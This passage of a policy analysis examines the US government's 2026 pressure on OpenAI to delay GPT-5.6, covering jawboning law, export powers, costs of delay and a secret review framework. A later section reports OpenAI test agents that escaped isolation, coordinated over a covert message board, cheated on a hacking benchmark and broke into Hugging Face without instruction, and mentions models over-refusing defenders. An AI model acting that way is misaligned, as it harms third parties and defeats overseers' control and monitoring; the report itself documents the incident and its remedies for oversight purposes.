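A request alone is weak evidence of coercion, since companies often turn down officials. The two White House offices that reportedly made this one mainly advise the president and coordinate policy, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter that shut down Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick called Altman after OpenAI had shown senior officials its plan for a limited release, and warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* similarly described the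 call as advice against even the limited launch.

This call is the best evidence of pressure, but it is second-hand, and Lutnick is not reported to have mentioned export controls or any other penalty. OpenAI began the limited preview two days after the call. The public accounts do not establish whether the other agencies had signed off by then. If they had, Lutnick had got the consent he wanted. If they had not, OpenAI went against his advice and suffered no known penalty, which would suggest it had a choice.

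Anthropic's experience gave OpenAI a reason to take any warning seriously. On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models, and when it did not, the government imposed export controls the same day. Three days later, Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argued that clause 3(c) "means nothing" if a model released without preclearance can suddenly face severe restrictions "anytime authorities are feeling spooked". The article appeared before the request to OpenAI became public, but its argument applies to a company deciding how to answer such a request.

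OpenAI could also see differences between the two cases. The government had quarrelled with Anthropic over military contracts and foreign access to Mythos. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the action against Anthropic was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. If the government was mainly targeting Anthropic, OpenAI had less to fear. OpenAI's talks with officials had also reportedly begun before Anthropic's models went offline. The shutdown therefore cannot explain why the talks started, though it may explain what OpenAI was willing to accept by the end.

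The approval of individual customers is better evidence of how officials saw their role than of whether OpenAI could refuse, because OpenAI could have freely agreed to a preview that included screening. Still, Altman's memo described that screening as approval.

An index of withheld records, which the Office of the National Cyber Director gave Protect Democracy in October, supports the same conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index lists 28 records dated from 25 June to 17 September. These records, all emails except for one Commerce Department letter, told AI companies which trusted partners officials had "cleared" for access to a model before its release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

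The earliest date is the day before OpenAI's preview began, but the index does not name any company or model. Some of the June records may concern Anthropic, which was negotiating access to Mythos 5 that week. Officials also compiled the index months later, so its wording may reflect the procedure they adopted in August. Even so, records about "cleared" partners are compatible with the July claim that officials never grant permission only if that claim was about the public launch alone. That is a fair reading, because the official was disputing the report of a green light for that launch.

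Several commentators concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (29 June 2026), Timothy B. Lee wrote that the request to OpenAI had settled whether officials were singling out Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later made the same charge against the August framework, calling it voluntary "in name only". Under a licensing system, however, a company that sells without a licence faces a penalty. OpenAI never tried to release GPT-5.6 over the government's objection, so nobody knows whether it would have faced one.

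### What refusal might have cost

OpenAI had more to lose than the sales of one model. The Miami Herald reported that it had filed confidentially on 8 June to sell shares to the public. An open fight with the government, or the sudden loss of its flagship model, would have come at a bad time for a company seeking investors. A delay that OpenAI expected to last only a few weeks would do it less harm.

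Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that suing could help a company, but slowly. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the administration banned its products from government work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge paused the ban. She wrote that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic" and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. A senior Pentagon official called the decision "a disgrace". Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court in mid-June.

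These risks would have existed even if no official had threatened OpenAI. Because of them, OpenAI probably saw some risk in refusing, but that does not prove it complied out of fear. OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release, and cooperation gave it a say in how the government's future reviews would work.

Before the request, the law firm Ropes & Gray described the June executive order as "voluntary in form." It warned that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure or damage to their reputation, particularly once their competitors had joined.

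### Powers the government could have used

The most obvious threat was another private letter like the one Lutnick had sent to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those usually concerned particular buyers, but the Anthropic order covered every foreign national anywhere, a breadth the article calls unprecedented.

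Whether such an order is lawful depends on what the government claims to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possible targets:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit export law best. But they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary customers.
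- Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use something that export rules already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. This would not obviously justify blocking harmless answers as well.
- Access to the running model is what the Anthropic order restricted. It is also the hardest target to defend, given the doubts about whether remote use is an export at all.

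In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to some remote use. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use. He still considered the government's case against Anthropic "facially plausible", meaning that a court could not dismiss it at a glance.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the government's side. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of technology with both civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. This supports treating the model as controlled technology, but it leaves open whether answering a question over the internet counts as exporting it.

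Harvard Law Review also examined the alternatives and found that none clearly supported the Anthropic order. Its analysis suggests the following limits on the powers available against OpenAI:

| Power | What it offers the government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private letter under export rules | An immediate licence requirement for one company | Remote use may not count as an export |
| Listing model weights as a controlled item | A standing rule for a whole class of models | The Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule in 2025, and API customers never receive the weights |
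| Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Control over many dealings with foreigners, including some cloud services | The act protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| The 2019 emergency order on foreign threats to information technology | A declared emergency that already covers technology services | It targets imports from foreign adversaries |

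Export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The essay considers this exemption a plausible defence for Anthropic, but OpenAI could hardly have used it for a model it had not yet released.

All four powers concern foreign people, foreign countries or goods and services that cross a border. None of them gives officials an obvious way to stop OpenAI from selling GPT-5.6 to an American company with American staff. The limited preview kept out nearly everyone, including Americans, so officials got more by asking than these laws would clearly have let them order. But an export order might have had the same practical effect if OpenAI, like Anthropic, could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

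These powers could harm a company despite the doubts about them, because it can lose its newest product in an afternoon, while a court may take months to decide whether the government acted lawfully. A week before OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the action against Anthropic had already made developers and their customers worry about further intervention. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, criticised the "arbitrary, unexplained deployment of export control authority", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*.

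### The law on informal pressure

American lawyers call this kind of pressure "jawboning". *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) describes it as officials using informal means to get others, usually private companies, to do what the officials cannot or do not want to compel. In an early example unrelated to speech, critics accused President Kennedy of jawboning in the early 1960s when he threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to get them to hold down prices.

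The GPT-5.6 request fits this description, but jawboning is often legal. Officials may criticise companies, appeal to their sense of duty and try to persuade them. The main constitutional limit on jawboning comes from the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and three Supreme Court cases define much of that limit.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what he had done in response. Rhode Island argued that he was free to ignore the notices. The Court disagreed because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" from public officers, and it struck down what it called a system of informal censorship. As Reason's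 *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) points out, the ruling covers pressure even from an agency that cannot enforce its wishes. It would therefore not be a complete defence that the White House offices have no power over model releases.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. It said she had told one insurance market that she would be less interested in pursuing its legal violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the case could go ahead. A plaintiff must plausibly allege that, in context, the official's conduct could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court did not decide whether the NRA's account was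 true.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how such a case can fail before a court considers whether the pressure was legal. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pushing platforms to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19. According to FIRE, a free-speech group, Missouri argued that the government had coerced private companies into policing speech it could not ban itself. The Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The plaintiffs could not sufficiently connect past harm to particular officials or show that future harm was likely.

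Lakier argues that *Vullo* should end a long disagreement among lower courts, some of which asked whether the pressure was strong enough to "overwhelm" the company, while others focused on what the officials intended. On Lakier's reading, officials break the rule whenever they deliberately use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works. If courts adopt that reading, even an offer of faster approval in return for a limited preview could matter. Under the stricter "overwhelm" test, OpenAI's calm public cooperation would count heavily against a claim.

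### Applying the cases to GPT-5.6

A plaintiff would first have to persuade a court that releasing an AI model involves protected speech. Otherwise the request looks more like Kennedy's pressure over steel prices, which these three cases do not address.

The law on this point is unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text it generates, but not its weights. They classify limits on API access as a prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it happens, and American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also argues that AI output is speech, but cites one of the first judges to consider the matter, who wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model]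 are speech".

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, discussed a closer example in April, when a plaintiff asked a court to make OpenAI cut off a particular ChatGPT user. The blog argued that OpenAI could choose to do this without raising a First Amendment problem, but that a court order would raise one because the user creates speech with ChatGPT. If that is right, OpenAI could freely decide to limit the GPT-5.6 preview without raising a constitutional problem, but a decision made under a threat might raise one.

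The plaintiff would then need evidence of that threat. *Vullo* allows courts to consider context, which here would include the shutdown of Anthropic's models and Lutnick's reported warning. But *Vullo* also involved an alleged offer of leniency in return for cooperation, and no comparable offer to OpenAI has become public. The emails between OpenAI and the government, or testimony about Lutnick's call, would be much stronger evidence than the order of events.

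Purpose is probably the weakest part of a claim. The Rhode Island commission objected to what the books said, and the NRA accused Vullo of punishing its political views. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reported in 2025 that two First Amendment experts thought *Vullo* gave AI companies a strong case against pressure over what their chatbots say about the president. The reported reason for limiting GPT-5.6 was its ability to hack computers. A court could see that as a concern about what a product does, especially when the government cites national security. The plaintiff could reply that the preview also blocked essays, translations and every other harmless use, and so restricted far more speech than the danger required.

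Government causation of the delay would be easier to prove than causation was in *Murthy*, because OpenAI publicly attributed the limited preview to the request. The government could answer that OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release. OpenAI would be the natural plaintiff, but it had little reason to sue officials whose cooperation it wanted. An excluded customer would have to show that it would have had access without the request.

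The general release on 9 July would make a lawsuit even harder. A court usually orders officials to stop something only if it is still happening or likely to happen again. Damages would also be hard to win. Vullo was a state official, and a federal statute lets people sue state officials for violating constitutional rights. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow a claim for damages against a federal agent for First Amendment retaliation.

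### Lawsuits

No lawsuit challenging the request to OpenAI has become public. The closest case is Legion LegalTech's June suit over the Anthropic order. The company, which makes software for lawyers, called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also claimed that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

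Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether Commerce has the power it used. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). A 13-day preview would have given a challenger even less time to get a decision.

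Protect Democracy's lawsuit, filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, seeks government records on the legal authority for the AI reviews, which companies take part and how officials choose trusted partners. It does not ask the court to rule on the GPT-5.6 request. The nonprofit's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government set up the process without any legal authority. That goes further than the evidence, since officials can ask a company to cooperate voluntarily without a special statute, though they would need one to compel cooperation.

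The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In its letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. When asked for the legal authority behind the reviews, it pointed to one of those records, a seven-page draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May. Bot Mutiny reports that the draft includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, about legal authority. The government withheld the draft on grounds including attorney-client privilege and the confidentiality of presidential communications. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those grounds as of 6 November.

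## Did the delay do more good than harm?

The request kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for 13 days, and the public evidence suggests that the delay changed little. The best-documented benefit was extra time for testers to find jailbreaks before everyone could use the models. The main harm was to the defenders and foreign customers who had to wait. There seem to be no public figures for weighing the benefit against the harm precisely.

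Altman wrote on X that GPT-5.6 was starting in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", according to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI. The alternative to the preview was therefore a public launch on 26 June. OpenAI's announcement did not say how it would have launched the models without the request.

Few people defended the government's approach. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer who has long called for more preparation for dangerous models, wrote in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that he had seen no one defend it. The best arguments for a limited preview come largely from people who disliked how the White House ran this one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, written earlier about Anthropic's Mythos, argued that companies should not decide alone how to deploy abilities that matter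 to national security, but complained that the White House had no concrete thresholds and was "playing it by ear".

### What can defenders repair in two weeks?

The main argument for a staged release is that defenders should have a strong model before attackers do, which is also the argument behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries gave it some urgency in a joint warning about AI, writing that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*).

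When OpenAI restricted a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, the software developer Andrew O'Shei welcomed the head start for large companies but objected that they depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets (*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, 2026). The volunteers who maintain those projects may face automated attacks without having had the same tools. This objection applies especially to the GPT-5.6 preview, which had only about 20 partners at first.

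There appears to be no public record of any flaw that a trusted partner found or fixed with GPT-5.6 during the 13 days. Because the partners' identities are secret, outsiders could not connect any repairs in July to the preview. The closest evidence comes from Irregular, whose testers used Sol to find the previously unknown flaw in fully updated phones. A malicious app could use the flaw to read, change or delete other apps' files. But Irregular was testing the model for OpenAI, and it is unclear whether its testers found the flaw during the preview.

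Patch the Planet, another OpenAI project, gives a rough idea of what defenders can do in that time. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched it in June, and it gives open-source maintainers access to OpenAI's tools. More than 30 projects had committed to taking part, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. CyberMaterial reported that the programme found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) in its first week. At that pace, it would produce about 130 in two weeks.

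A proposed change protects nobody until a maintainer accepts it and users install the new version, and maintainers were already far behind on Mythos Preview's findings in April. Patch the Planet was a different project from the preview, so its figures give only a rough sense of scale. They also do not show how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited.

Two weeks is probably enough for a company to find and fix serious flaws in systems it runs itself, such as its servers, but it is much too short to secure software that millions of other people have to update. In one of Irregular's tests, Sol exploited a flaw after developers had published a fix but days before users received it. Even if GPT-5.6's partners worked quickly, much of the benefit to the public would have come after 9 July.

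### More time to find jailbreaks

OpenAI also wanted the partners to try out its safeguards in everyday use, but it has not credited them with any specific improvement.

The argument that the delay helped expert testing is stronger. It gave the private red-teaming organisations 36 days to test the models before the public launch, instead of the 23 they would have had if OpenAI had launched on 26 June. It is unclear how many jailbreaks they and Britain's AISI found after 26 June, but attackers could not use any that OpenAI blocked before the launch on 9 July.

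The extra time did not solve the underlying problem, because AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks shortly before the release. The testers also did not need the government to review a list of customers, since they had their own access to the models and could have done the same work while OpenAI held back the launch for everyone else. Altman similarly wrote on X that a required preview period for extended red teaming "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

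The preview also gave officials more time. A source told Axios that the administration wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" after the talks. His comment suggests that officials were able to examine the model seriously.

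But officials could learn about GPT-5.6 without restricting who bought it, and had done so before the preview began. The restriction mainly gave them 13 more days to finish testing and prepare the government's own defences. What they did in that time to protect government systems is not publicly known.

### Defenders and foreign customers

OpenAI's rules for the preview support its complaint that cyber defenders lost out. OpenAI said on a help page that membership in Trusted Access for Cyber did not make someone eligible for GPT-5.6, even if they had completed identity verification. So people OpenAI had already vetted had to wait with everyone else.

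But verified defenders already had a specialized model, the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Neowin, it beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym and scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. Sol scored lower on ExploitGym, at 33.7%, but the test conditions probably differed, since Neowin put the standard GPT-5.5 at 25.95% and OpenAI's July figure for it was 15.1%.

GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore reduced the delay's harm to vetted defenders, but it also weakens the case for the preview. If many defenders already had a tool of similar strength, the trusted partners gained less from having GPT-5.6 first.

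For some defenders, safeguards were a longer-lasting problem than the preview. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. OpenAI's new programme gave approved members access to Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and to a separate GPT-5.6-Cyber model for more advanced work. The programme came 32 days after the general release, a gap more than twice as long as the preview.

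Foreign governments worried about depending on Washington. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, cited a Semafor report that US allies were frustrated at suddenly needing American approval to use advanced models. The day before OpenAI's announcement, the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National asked the State Department whether the recent restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains with allies. According to Combs in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, a representative replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

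That answer justifies restrictions in general, but not making a bank or hospital in an allied country wait. The practical harm was limited in this case because most American customers waited just as long. Allies had more reason to worry about future models, because a longer preview limited mostly to American organisations could put their companies at a real disadvantage.

### Could officials favour some companies?

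John Coleman, legislative counsel at the free-speech group FIRE, told The National that a few people were gaining control over a powerful technology "without democratic transparency and accountability". Paul Roetzer of SmarterX predicted that release decisions would become political and that American companies, government agencies and trusted partners would get access first.

Mowshowitz also disliked leaving these decisions to the White House, and expected Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI. But he saw the request to OpenAI as a sign that the process was less unfair than it had seemed when it affected only Anthropic. He thought the remaining difference in treatment would probably be manageable.

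The outcomes so far partly support him. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks, while OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days. Both companies had to satisfy officials about their safeguards. But a company suffers more when customers lose a product they already use than when a new one arrives late.

The standards for jailbreaks also look uneven. Officials acted against Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 went on general release after AISI had found universal ones, which Forkast highlighted as a central security concern. The government has not explained the difference. There is no public evidence that officials favoured or rejected any particular company as a trusted partner, but such evidence would be hard to find because the list and the criteria are secret.

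### Lost sales

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, made the main commercial argument against delay in an essay that Willison (2026) excerpted on the day of the announcement. Ball argued that AI companies recover a significant part of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the first few months after release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay uses up some of the most profitable time. He also argued that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve only the companies that the government approves.

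Ball had a stake in the matter because OpenAI had just hired him as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* His argument is still plausible. If a model earns most of its profit over three months and rivals do not wait, a 13-day delay removes about a seventh of that time.

OpenAI probably lost less than a seventh of the profit. Customers could keep paying for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI lost only the extra business the new models would have brought in. It also earned something from the trusted partners if they paid. There seems to be no public estimate of the difference.

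Anthropic was the most obvious beneficiary. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, so for eight days Anthropic could sell its newest public model while OpenAI's was still in limited preview. Some customers who chose Fable during that time might have done so anyway. Axios quoted testers who had used both models and preferred Fable, although others found GPT-5.6 more reliable for regular tasks. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week of OpenAI's launch.

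### Did Chinese developers catch up?

Trump officials had spent 2025 arguing that AI regulation would help China, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The AI commentator Andrew Curran made a similar argument about staged releases in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. Curran estimated that Chinese models were roughly nine months behind. He predicted that they would start closing the gap if every American release had to be slow, and that users could then choose equally good open-source models.

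Mowshowitz agreed with the nine-month estimate but was less worried. If releases took two months longer, the United States would still be seven months ahead, which he considered enough. He called the first few weeks of delay mostly "free", because companies need time to prepare in other ways anyway, but thought regular delays of several months would be dangerous. On the nine-month estimate, the GPT-5.6 preview reduced the American lead by about a twentieth, and only in publicly available models.

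The preview may have slowed some Chinese developers slightly, because distilling a model requires access to it. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities. Nobody could do the same to GPT-5.6 until 9 July, unless they got access through a partner.

The lead may also be smaller in hacking than in general ability. The same newsletter reported that 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, had announced a tool that it said matched Mythos's cyber abilities. If the company is right, keeping American models from attackers for two weeks does less good, because some attackers may soon have an alternative. No public evidence shows that any Chinese developer gained ground because of the 13-day delay.

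Curran and Mowshowitz also agreed that the delay slowed the release of models but not their development. Curran expected the gap between what companies use internally and what they sell to keep widening. Some of the most serious trouble was developing inside OpenAI while officials were reviewing its customers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

There seems to be no public report of a customer using GPT-5.6 for a serious attack in the weeks after 9 July, and the best-known attack involving the model that month did not come from a customer. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the preview helped, because attackers rarely reveal their tools and OpenAI's safeguards had changed little since June.

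On 11 July, two days after the general release, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human had told them to. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a hacking test, with reduced safeguards, as it had in earlier hacking tests. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned an internal service for installing software into a message board and also used the service to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

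Many of the agents were stuck. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most agents had already found the required flag by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking outside systems in search of a better answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

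Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Others refused, and one described what it saw on the board as "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

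The attackers carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models four days later.

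The trouble had started long before the break-in and continued throughout the limited preview:

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's agents | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | Not yet announced |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the internal software service | Limited preview begins |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and rebuilds the service; agents set up a new message board | Limited preview continues |
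| 9 July | An agent breaks into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | General release |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | On general release |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity after agents attack its own research systems | On general release |

### Which models were responsible?

OpenAI's first account made GPT-5.6 look more central than it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". "Pre-release" suggested that the second model would soon go on sale. A week later, OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that it had since cut off its researchers' access to it.

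The August report showed more clearly that Sol took part in the break-in but did not lead it. The prototype, a model comparable in scale to Sol that OpenAI called Internal Model 1, carried out the main attack. Agents running on Sol also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset there.

### Why a limit on customers could not prevent it

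The agents were running on OpenAI's research computers at the request of its staff, so shutting out every customer on 26 June would not have stopped the tests. Internal Model 1 was not part of the release under review. OpenAI never planned to sell it, so a process that starts with a planned launch could have missed it.

Most of the safeguards that OpenAI had strengthened for the public were also missing. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the models had none of the cyber safeguards, standard instructions or automatic reviews that customers' versions have. The company later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI had not switched it on for these tests.

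The incident supports the government's concern about what such models can do. OpenAI concluded that the hacking skills AISI had measured in simulations also worked against real systems. That is a good reason to check a model's safeguards before its public release, even though this check would not have protected Hugging Face.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, instead called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company had started investigating the attack with its own open-source models, and OpenAI admitted it to Trusted Access only afterwards. GPT-5.6 was already on general release when the agents attacked, so the preview did not deprive Hugging Face of it. Had the attack come two weeks earlier, Hugging Face would have needed to be one of the trusted partners to use the model.

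OpenAI's main remedies apply inside the company. It is isolating its test computers more strictly and now monitors the reasoning of all models at Sol's level or above when they use tools in training or tests. If the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

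## How were later models handled?

GPT-5.6 reached the public three weeks before the government had a procedure for reviewing such models. The administration finished that procedure, the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409, by the 1 August deadline but refused to publish it. The government reviewed OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before its launch on 3 September. As far as public accounts show, this time OpenAI itself decided to delay the model and give selected organisations access first.

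Companies continued to show officials their models while the framework was unfinished. On 21 July, Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release, according to Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

### The August framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the deadline. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. An official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three.

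The next day, companies met officials at the White House to review the framework. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies were present. Accounts differ on how settled the text was. Forlini described it as a draft and reported that people at the meeting had suggested a further event. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the arrangement. The official who called the framework complete also mentioned continuing talks about "next steps", so the text may have been finished while its use was still under discussion.

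What outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed sources and press reports, which Nolan brought together two days after the meeting:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the files to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- A developer that volunteers a model for the review of up to 30 days should submit it as close to launch-ready as possible.
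- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The government keeps submitted models in high-security environments and logs access to them in detail.

The second and third points resemble the handling of GPT-5.6, when OpenAI also dealt with several offices over a nearly finished product. Testing a model late lets officials examine the safeguards customers will encounter. But if they find a problem that requires new training, the company will already have planned its launch.

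Nolan also cited an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. She took this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of a model while officials examined it, though the phrase might refer to government employees. If her reading is right, the framework would cover some of the internal use that the GPT-5.6 preview did not restrict.

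### Open models and smaller companies

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan pointed out that this excludes the models Washington worries about most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. However, including them would probably have achieved little, since these companies have no evident reason to volunteer their models for an American national security review.

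The exclusion matters more to American developers, who could gain or lose from it. A company trying to catch up with the leaders would face one less obstacle, but customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Security is another argument for including open models. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the last chance to act on test results is before release.

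Smaller companies complained about access to the rules as well as their content. Forlini reported that some of them attended on 4 August, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cited a Semafor report that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. A company that has not seen the rules has to guess whether its next model might qualify and whether to allow a month for the review, while its largest competitors can plan for both.

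### The dispute over secrecy

The executive order requires the benchmarking process, but not the framework, to be classified. Axios reported that policymakers and other observers had therefore expected to see the details. The White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean officials were going "to broadcast them to everyone".

That refusal gives no reason. Hiding the tests and the threshold is plausibly justified, because developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn what American agencies look for. These reasons do not obviously apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, protecting a developer's trade secrets or deciding when a review ends.

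Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote on X, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the administration was devising a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency, rather than the national security apparatus, to oversee AI in public view. She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a civilian-led federal framework.

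These critics disagree about how strict the rules should be, but all object to how the White House made or kept them. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in a joint letter to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest AI companies and left everyone else uninformed, according to Stan.

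There seems to be no public reply to the letter. The official's remark about broadcasting came a month before the letter, and the White House still had no plan to release the text when Astra launched, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Protect Democracy's lawsuit had not made the process public by the end of October either.

### OpenAI delays Astra

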